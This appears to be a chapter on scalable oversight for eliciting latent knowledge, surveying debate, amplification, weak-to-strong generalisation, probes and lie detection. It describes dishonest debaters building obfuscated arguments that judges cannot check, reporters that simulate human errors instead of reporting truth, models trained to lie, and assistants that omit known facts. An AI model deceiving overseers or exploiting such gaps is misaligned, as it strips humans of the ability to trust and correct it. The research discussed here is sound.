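Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, all new to it. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, marks that human summaries sometimes got too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors built up through the tree. Wu and colleagues had expected training on the entire tree to work better, but training on its first small section worked about as well.

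Some of the errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, meaning a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A resentment that builds over many chapters is harder to catch, because each hint may be too slight to include in a chapter summary, and whoever works from the summaries won't know to ask about it.

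Wu and colleagues' work on summarising books is the best early evidence that people can supervise work they haven't seen in full, because real people gave the feedback and real errors interfered. The scores are old, and a newer model would do better. But summarising can be divided in an obvious way that hardly changes from one book to the next, and Wu and colleagues say it is still an open problem which tasks divide well.

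### Following one branch

All these schemes carry out every consultation in the tree. The SmartVault tree needed 19,531 consultations to produce one label, although any path from the root to the bottom includes only seven people. In debate, the aim is to examine one such path and trust the rest of the tree.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two AI systems before a human judge. Suppose one debater claims that the video shows what is really in the vault. It supports this with answers to the five sub-questions, one of which is that none of the actions affected the camera. Its opponent picks that answer to attack. The first debater supports it with five more answers, the opponent picks again, and after six choices they are arguing about whether command 212 restarts the image processor. The judge can settle this from a page of the manual.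 The opponent wins if the first debater's answer to this last question is false.

In amplification, an independent copy of the assistant answers each sub-question. In debate, the debater who made the original claim answers them all, and it has to be able to defend every answer because it can't predict which one the opponent will choose. Checking a single path through the sub-questions can therefore be enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why checking only one path is useful. A computation that is short for an AI can become so long, when written in steps a human can judge, that even the AI couldn't write it all out. The debaters use the short computation to guide them through the long one.

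In the theory behind this, a judge who can check only short computations could answer NP questions directly, but could answer any question in PSPACE by watching a debate. NP contains problems where someone can quickly check a "yes" answer using a short piece of evidence, such as a completed Sudoku grid. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which no real system will do.

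Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a model that could see only a few pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. No human took part, and the debaters only had to choose pixels, so the task did not require breaking a question into parts.

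Later studies did use human judges, mostly on questions about short stories. An early attempt found no significant benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a significant benefit with questions from the same collection, when debaters could quote the story and the judge could question them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the 2023 team's explanations for the different result: judges could continue the debate for as long as they liked and couldn't read any of the story, so the debaters had more to tell them. These results support debate as a way to pass on facts that one side can quote, but a scientific argument often has no decisive passage to quote.

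### A flaw that neither side can find

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported debates between people, mostly about physics questions with surprising answers. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. AI debaters are easy to copy, so the remedy for them is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which can't yet tell which meaning will be convenient.

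They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody can factor, has any prime factors smaller than itself. An honest debater can prove that it does with a quick test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but doesn't know which. Repeatedly choosing correctly would narrow down a factor, which nobody can do.

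Some numbers show what this does to the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. Ten choices between halves lead to a single step. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can take the judge straight there. If nobody knows, the ten choices are guesses and find the mistake once in 1,024 times. Say the judge starts with even odds that the argument is sound or has exactly one false step. After *n* different steps, picked at random, have all turned out to be correct,

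P(sound) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *n*/1,024))

| Steps checked without finding a mistake | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.02% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 512 | 66.7% |
| 971 | 95.1% |

To be 95% sure, the judge has to check almost the entire argument, so debate saves hardly any work. But 28 checks would be enough for an argument that could be wrong only if at least a tenth of its steps were false. Barnes and Christiano likewise conclude, in general terms, that when debaters can't find the flaws, judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter.

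Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The arguments about physics worried them more. A dishonest debater could start with a wrong answer and pick a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Repeating this many times produces a long argument that almost certainly contains false claims, but neither side knows which ones they are. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

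Honest arguments could look much the same. The published excerpts from two honest argument trees each had about 30 points, even though more than half of each tree was missing. The largest disagreement at the bottom was over whether a statement was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. If an argument needs 30 independent steps that are each 96% likely, it has a 0.96³⁰, or 29%, chance of being right. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. A judge therefore has to notice differences of a few percentage points in statements about icebergs or trains, which most people can't do.

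This experiment used human debaters and human judges, so it bears directly on the scheme. Barnes and Christiano think amplification may have the same limitation. Even if every assistant in the tree is honest, one can still pass a long argument up the tree with a flaw that neither it nor the overseer can find. If training rewards answers that overseers accept, it may reward such arguments.

An expert's reasons may also be structured differently from any argument a layperson can follow, as with Ramanujan's intuitions. The SmartVault predictor's internal concepts could let it quickly infer that the diamond is missing without helping it find the false step in an argument made for people.

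### Betting on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges only the last subclaim. In each round, Alice's gain or loss depends on how far Bob's probability was from the next estimate, or from the human's verdict in the last round.

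Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims and one is false, but neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, bets that 90% is too low, and a human settles it. She wins 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she wins 0.1 every time. Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't exploit, and he never has to say where the flaw is. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater lost by admitting that any one step was probably fine.

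The full game has several rounds with rising stakes, so that an honest Alice can recover at the end whatever she lost to a dishonest Bob. It also gives Alice a reward at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the depth of the division, *q* the number of subclaims at each step, and ρ a measure of how easily small doubts can overturn the argument. If Alice is honest and the assumptions hold, her average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any Alice at all, there is some Bob who can hold her average payoff to

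P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation. A prover who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one.

The first half assumes that Alice can answer every question in her own division correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the claim is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its *q* steps has ρ = *q*, the largest value possible. The rules therefore suit conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping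 evidence, and are least suited to long chains of deductions.

The second half doesn't need stability. An honest argument that isn't stable enough may lose, but a false one still can't win on average. A safeguard should err in this direction, though it means that overseers would sometimes reject a correct answer to a hard question.

The bound on Bob's work grows in proportion to *q* × 2³*ᑫ*/η². With five subclaims per step, 2³*ᑫ* is 32,768, and with ten it is about a billion. The error η also has to be smaller than the honest prover's payoff. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 6, that payoff is 1/16,384, so 1/η² is above 268 million. The bound counts calls to a model, which are much cheaper than human judgments, and a trained estimator might need far fewer calls than the theorem allows. But for a tree as small as the SmartVault one, asking all 19,531 questions would take less work than the bound allows.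 The theorem mainly describes how the work grows for much larger arguments.

Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the original preprint's definition of stability. No experiment with people or models accompanies the theorem. One researcher was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments threaten schemes that divide tasks. That seems fair, because the result assumes that Alice can already divide her argument into questions she can answer. Nobody has shown that knowledge a predictor gained from patterns in its data can be divided this way.

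### Models that consult themselves

Language models can now carry out a tree of consultations without people. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model writes code to search a long document, cut it up and call copies of itself on the pieces, instead of reading the document directly. The method handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model could normally read. On four kinds of long task, GPT-5 with this method scored a median of 26% higher than a version that repeatedly compressed its notes, and 13% higher than the coding tool Claude Code.

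The recursive method also beat another coding method by 130%, even though that method could call copies of the model too, so the consultations can't explain the whole improvement. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that recursion adds only marginal gains. It compared the recursive method with one in which a single model writes several programs to search the text and uses its own uncertainty to revise them, without calling any copies. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, the method without copies could be faster and more accurate. Much of the benefit may come from letting a model search the text with code, which is useful but isn't evidence that short consultations add up to deeper understanding.

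*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a much longer computation. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system used separate calls to a language model for each move, removed errors by voting on each step, and finished without a mistake.

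This result answers one old worry about trees by showing that small errors need not ruin a very long chain of short consultations, as long as each step has a clear right answer. But the way to divide the puzzle was already known. To move 20 disks, you move the top 19 out of the way, move the largest, and put the 19 back on top. Carrying out the million steps took patience and accuracy, but it didn't require discovering anything.

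### Losing sight of the question

Oversight is a messier task, and dividing it can go wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but missed whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

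The SmartVault tree could fail in this way. A person who receives the question "Does command 212 restart the image processor?" can answer it perfectly without learning that anyone suspects tampering. If the person at the root hasn't thought to compare that answer with the reading from the scale, nobody else will. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the finding second-hand, and better instructions might have improved the result. Still, the poor result deserves more weight because deception is much closer to the problem of latent knowledge than reading comprehension is.

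Even a good division of a question may leave the hardest part undivided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how people would judge whether a new AI agent is scheming. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment is to that question. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Dividing the task is still worthwhile if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in AI safety research.

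### Research questions without a recipe

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls, further credit for experiments, and open web access. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

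The agents did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, mainly because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them. A second attempt at one of the questions, using a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol), had nearly all the same problems.

Surprisingly, the agents began by proposing directions much like those in the original research. They then tested these directions on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were weak. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit for model calls unspent. They could divide the question into sensible parts, but they couldn't tell what evidence would settle each part or when to start again.

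The AI reviewers that the agents consulted did better. Over dozens of rounds, they never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewers' performance gives some support to Christiano's hope that a tree can evaluate a proposal it couldn't have produced, which is closer to an overseer's job. The evidence is weak because the study covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and no person took part in the research itself. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

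Models look more capable in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. Some come with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. For these, no human needs to be able to find the division into steps, or even follow it, as long as people check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The other manuscripts have no such check, so their readers, like the judge with 1,024 steps, may find every step they look at correct and still not know whether the theorem is true.

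The formal proofs show that people can trust some of a model's discoveries without a tree of human consultations. But this is possible only because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what counts as a valid step. Nobody has written similar rules for concluding from a predictor's internal variables that the diamond is gone.

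## Can finite and fallible human data train the system?

Without such rules, developers have to train the system on human answers. They can collect only a limited number, and some will be wrong. HCH avoids both problems by definition, because every copy imitates H perfectly and H can consult as many copies as necessary. Christiano also defined a version that somebody could build. For a prediction algorithm P,

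HCHᴾ = P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCHᴾ

HCHᴾ will generally be worse than P's prediction of what HCH would say, because P has to guess afresh at every level, using its own guesses from the level below. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected that it would be less capable.

More data helps if P was trained on too few answers, and voting helps if people make occasional mistakes. Neither helps if people consistently make the same mistake.

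### Too few examples

A round of distillation with 10,000 examples contains 10,000 human answers, but the SmartVault tree alone has 19,531 consultations, nearly twice as many. The assistant therefore has to answer many questions that no human has answered. If none of the training examples involved reading a manual, it may do badly when asked whether command 212 restarts the image processor.

Testing the assistant takes data too. Suppose the developers want to show that it gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions wrong. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *N* test questions would be

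(1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

This falls below 5% only after about 30,000 questions, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each. The test also covers only the kinds of question it includes, and someone has to know the right answers.

A large company could afford ten times as many examples. Seven rounds would then take 175,000 hours, about 88 years of one person's full-time work. The extra examples would cover many more kinds of question, but they still wouldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because the two agree on everything people can label correctly.

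### Random mistakes

Suppose each answer in the tree is wrong with probability *p* = 1/10,000, the mistakes are independent, and the answer at the root is right only if all the others are. The tree then succeeds with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^19,531 ≈ e^(−1.953) ≈ 0.14

In a smaller example from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, a model misbehaves 1% of the time, so a process that needs ten good decisions from it fails 9.6% of the time.

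The calculation overstates the effect of errors, since many wrong answers would do no harm. For example, if the copy studying the shadows makes a mistake, the missing reading from the scale may still reveal the theft. But the assumed accuracy is optimistic, because few people working for 15 minutes on an unfamiliar question would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

If three people answer each question independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

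3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*² = 3/100,000,000

With 19,531 such votes, the chance that any of them goes wrong is about 0.06%.

The vote has to happen at every question. Running the whole tree three times and taking a majority vote on the final answers would be less accurate than running it once. If the root question is yes-or-no and any mistake flips the answer, each tree is right 14% of the time, and the majority is right only about 5% of the time.

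### What voting costs

Voting takes the least work when three people receive the same five sub-answers and each draws a conclusion, which triples the work. But then all three rely on the same sub-questions, so if nobody asked about the scale, none of them can notice that it gave no reading. To be fully independent, each voter has to choose their own sub-questions, and each of those needs three voters with their own sub-trees, so the work triples again at every level.

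| Arrangement | Consultations | Hours of work | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to each question | 19,531 | 4,883 | 86% |
| Three voters who share the same sub-answers | 58,593 | 14,648 | 0.06% |
| Three voters who each have their own sub-tree | 36,612,723 | 9.2 million | 0.000003% |

Distillation greatly reduces the work of using independent voters. Developers can train three separate assistants in each round and put every sub-question to all three, since each assistant replaces a whole sub-tree. This triples the number of training runs, but the work no longer multiplies from level to level.

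Without voting, distillation lets mistakes build up as they do in the tree. Let *e*ₙ be the error rate of A[*n*], *p* the chance that H slips, and *d* the chance that training adds a mistake of its own. Then

*e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *p* + *d* + 5*e*ₙ

If training adds no mistakes, every sub-answer matters, and *p* is 1 in 10,000, then A[3] is wrong about 1.5% of the time, A[4] 7.5%, A[5] 32%, and A[6] 86%. If training instead adds one mistake per 1,000 answers, which would still be very good for a neural network, A[4] is wrong more than half the time.

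### Reliability amplification

Christiano described this problem in 2016 and proposed reliability amplification to fix it. He imagined an agent that behaves well with probability 1 − ε and could do anything the rest of the time. Three copies of the agent discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each copy then marks every answer it approves of, and the group picks at random from those with the most approvals.

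The probability that two or more of the copies misbehave is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability that exactly one misbehaves is about 3ε. If the group then picked an answer at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be ε. The group improves on a single agent only if the two good copies can recognise a good answer more often than chance.

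Copies can easily agree when there is one right answer. Two careful people who read the manual will agree about command 212. But there are many good ways to choose five sub-questions, so good copies may disagree. Christiano gives an extreme case, in which an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree, there may be no way to pick out the bad one, and the failure rate then never falls below 1%. Work that takes several steps is harder still. Each copy may have a sensible plan, but after the group has followed one copy's plan for a while, the others may not know how to finish it. The copies therefore need shared notes good enough for any of them to take over.

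Christiano hopes to alternate this step with ordinary amplification. Amplification raises the error rate by a roughly constant factor, whereas voting can at best replace ε with something proportional to ε². The squared term wins when ε is small. Suppose H and the assistants each err with probability ε. An answer that needs H and five correct sub-answers fails with probability of up to 6ε. A majority of three such answers then fails with probability of about

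3 × (6ε)² = 108ε²

This is less than ε when ε is below 1/108, or slightly under 1%. An assistant with an error rate below that threshold can be more reliable after a round than before it.

John von Neumann found a similar limit for computers built from unreliable parts. If the part that takes the majority of three inputs fails at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than its inputs. In the tree, the equivalent part is whoever decides whether two written answers mean the same thing.

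Reliability amplification also reduces capability, because the copies have to spend some of their 15 minutes checking each other's proposals. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that alternating the two steps would make the assistants both more capable and more reliable.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that each person slips once in 10,000 questions, or that everyone gets the same one question in 10,000 wrong. In the second case, all three voters give the same wrong answer, and the tree succeeds 14% of the time with or without voting. Even if voters share only a tenth of their mistakes, voting leaves an error rate of at least 1 in 100,000, and the tree fails about 18% of the time instead of 0.06%. As one reader pointed out to Christiano, voting increases the error rate on questions that most agents get wrong. If each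 voter has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Assistants with the same training are likely to share many mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that recursive oversight and debate may not work because they have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

More data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a strong model that has biases from its original training and then learns from a weaker supervisor's biased labels. In its mathematical framework, combining the two sets of biases generally doesn't bring the model ever closer to the truth as the data grows. In the SmartVault, if people never think to check the scale, an assistant trained on a million of their answers will learn not to check it.

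*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), considers how debate could tolerate such mistakes. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. In its version of debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with anything he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds no matter which set of answers Bob replaces.

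The difficulty is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose people normally get a billion questions and answer 1 in 10,000 wrong. Their 100,000 wrong answers would be five times the number of questions in the SmartVault tree, so they could be wrong about everything in the tree and still meet the assumption. The AISI researchers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. These are easy to collect, but they may be so strange that people's accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't predict well how accurately they would answer them.

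A reader asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops being useful, then lowering it slightly. The second method is a practical way to choose ε, but it doesn't show that people make that few mistakes.

Earlier experiments may overstate how well people can oversee AI models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show people successfully checking models with simple methods. They concluded that people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

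### Why the human simulator benefits

Random mistakes don't favour either reporter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 labels are wrong because somebody pressed the wrong key. Neither the direct translator nor the human simulator can predict these mistakes, so both are marked wrong on those 10 questions. But if the 10 labels are wrong because people always mistake a mirror image for the diamond, the human simulator predicts the mistake and matches every label. The direct translator says the diamond is gone and is marked wrong on those 10 questions, even though its answers are correct.

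Christiano and colleagues conclude that training needs, in some sense, zero systematic error. But they add that a training method that prefers the honest reporter on perfect data will also tolerate a small amount of error. For example, if a penalty on slow reporters gives the honest reporter an advantage equal to three wrong answers, training will still favor it after two systematic mistakes but not after four. Nobody knows how large this margin would be, because nobody has a method that reliably prefers the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues treat the lack of such a method as the deeper problem and discuss data errors mainly in an appendix. Yudkowsky expected errors of this kind to cause trouble once AI became powerful enough.

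One of ARC's remedies is to stop rewarding the reporter for exactly matching human answers. Under that reward, even a labeller's habit of writing "yep" instead of "yes" gives the human simulator an advantage. ARC suggests generating an alternative to each answer and penalising the original only if a person is confident that the original is clearly worse. An honest answer to a question that people understand should almost never fail this test. But a reporter that gives the diamond a 10% chance of being in the vault isn't clearly wrong if the diamond turns out to be there. To avoid this problem, the predictor can produce one complete, definite account of what happened, and the reporter can answer questions about that account. Repeating this for many accounts gives a probability.

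Labellers can still be confidently wrong, so ARC would also train an AI critic to point out how they might be mistaken. It doesn't matter if the critic often persuades them to give no verdict, as long as enough confident verdicts remain. Christiano and colleagues expect that finding these possible mistakes would be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, the truth about them and people's judgments. They admit that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might make a person doubt anything, and hope that amplification or debate would prevent this.

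A smaller training set is also more likely to be free of errors. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, ARC can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, the chance that the data has no mistakes is only 37%, but at 1 in 100,000 it is 90%. However, some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor, may favour the human simulator. ARC also expects an honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translating the predictor's concepts is complicated.

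As an illustration, if the reporter needed a billion examples with no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion. At 15 minutes each, labeling them would take 250 million hours, or 125,000 years of one person's full-time work. If each label came from a full tree of 19,531 consultations and every consultation had to be right, the error rate per consultation would have to be about one in 20 trillion.

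Christiano and colleagues think that with enough care and paranoia, people could get the error rate on a single label down to one in a billion. They think taking such care over every label might cost too much, so they would look for the few labels that make a big difference. Developers would collect situations where the two reporters disagree and estimate how much each training example pushes the reporter towards one answer or the other. They could then discard the most influential outliers or relabel them more carefully.

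These remedies protect mostly against carelessness and much less against ignorance. Rechecking should work well for the mirror, because a careful person who looks at those 10 labels again will probably notice the reflection. It won't work for the attack based on an unknown fact about transistors, since the careful person doesn't know that fact either. If the same mistake affects a large share of the labels, those labels won't look like outliers.

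### Students that outperform their teachers

Some flawed labels may be good enough if a model can see past the flaws. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a weak model play the part of the human. The weak model labelled a set of questions, and a much stronger model trained on the labels. Burns and colleagues compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels:

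gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor. With an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

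Encouragingly, the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons the problem may have been too easy. A strong model probably hasn't already learned how a weaker model errs, whereas a future model will know a great deal about how people err. The models had also read plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, and knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to bring out.

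Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some of the weak supervisor's labels harm the strong model. They trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model could already answer, and used the model's own answers as labels for those. This beat the competing methods on three benchmarks. The same approach could stop assisted humans from overruling a predictor on questions it answers better than they do, but developers would have to trust the classifier in cases that nobody can check.

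### Looking inside quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the right answer with the first digit raised by one, so he accepts 32 + 45 = 87 and rejects 32 + 45 = 77.

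Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two differ only on Bob's questions. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, even when the model gave Bob's wrong answers.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, they recovered 75%, for an AUROC of just under 0.8. On science questions, the same method recovered only 40%.

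This is decent evidence that something like a direct translator can emerge from labels on easy questions alone. However, the largest models had 12 billion parameters, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers had also rewarded the models for keeping track of the truth, whereas the SmartVault predictor is trained only to predict a video.

### Tests with more tempting mistakes

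*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that works without human labels by searching for a set of answers that the model judges consistent and can predict from one another. On a task where the models were far better than people, five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with them did not bring out its full ability. The label-free method fails when the concept people care about isn't prominent in the model. For example, it couldn't discover somebody's preference for poems that mention the sun.

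The most prominent concept may not be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods and probes trained on easy questions. In one test, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Somebody's belief seems easier to mistake for the truth than a stylistic feature is, which is a problem for anyone trying to avoid a human simulator.

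When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The methods were also roughly as confident on matters of political opinion as on maths.

Another task was to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe. The label-free methods never scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. Such easy labels transferred remarkably far, but no method worked reliably across the tests, and combining methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which might do better. They warn that when people have no correct answers to compare with, a method could fail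 without anyone noticing until the failure was catastrophic.

### Training for honesty

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Training can make models more honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people worked best. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the work, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, models could often spot their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, and fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%. That is a large improvement, and none of the training examples had to come from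 the cases that fool people. But a reporter that is honest 65% of the time would still be too unreliable to guard a diamond.

In a 2026 study, Anthropic trained separate models to detect lies. ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026) reports that their AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. On those other kinds, the trained detectors did little better than models that were only told to look for lies, and larger models given such instructions often did better than the trained detectors. A lie detector would also miss a model that leaves out the theft without saying anything false.

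Some earlier results are hard to interpret because the test models may not have been lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving explain in *Did you lie?* that a model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or learned the words as a reflex. They survey seven families of models trained to lie and, for most of them, find only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. They also built 13 new models and verified their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. These models provide a fairer test of lie detectors, but the test leaves out beliefs that a model never writes down, which could include the SmartVault predictor's knowledge of the theft.

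## Does the scheme assume what it is meant to solve?

The assistants in the tree are trained models too, so they may also have beliefs they never write down. If developers can't trust the assistants until they know what the assistants know, the scheme seems to need a solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. The same worry comes up when people study the predictor's model of the world and when they train new models to help them.

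A method can use itself without going in a circle. To calculate 4!, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, a program can use the rule

*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1)!

This leads it to 3!, then 2!, then 1!, which is 1, and it can work back up to 24. The rule

*n*! = (*n* + 1)!/(*n* + 1)

is just as true, but a program that uses it to find 4! needs 5!, then 6!, and never finishes. A recursion is legitimate if somebody can solve a base case without it, and if every step replaces the problem with problems closer to that base case. "Closer" needs a measure that can't keep falling forever, such as the whole number *n*.

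### Assistants that leave things out

Suppose A[5] is asked which of the vault's actions affect the camera, and it leaves out command 212, which it knows restarts the image processor. To catch the omission, developers would have to find out what A[5] knows. Using the tree for that would be circular, because the tree already depends on trustworthy assistants.

Christiano's inductive argument avoids circularity because H checks A[5] with copies of A[4], and so on down to A[0], which H can check alone. The number in brackets corresponds to *n* in the factorial. Christiano and colleagues call alignment in such schemes an "inductive invariant", a property that each step preserves.

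In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, Christiano described how a check might work. He imagined an AI that starts with some facts, derives new facts from them by fixed rules, and finally looks for an action that will get its reward button pressed. Developers could train it to report the facts instead. A person who has seen the facts up to step *n* − 1 can judge the fact at step *n* much more easily. In the vault, the facts might be:

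1. The vault sent command 212 at 3:14.
2. Command 212 restarts the image processor.
3. The processor takes two seconds to restart.
4. While it restarts, the recorder repeats the last picture it received.
5. For two seconds after 3:14, the video did not show what was in the vault.

The fifth fact is hard to judge from the video but easy to judge from the other four. Christiano admits that no real neural network would work so neatly. The check also requires the AI to reason in small steps. If it goes straight from the first fact to the fifth and can't fill in the gap, the person has nothing to check.

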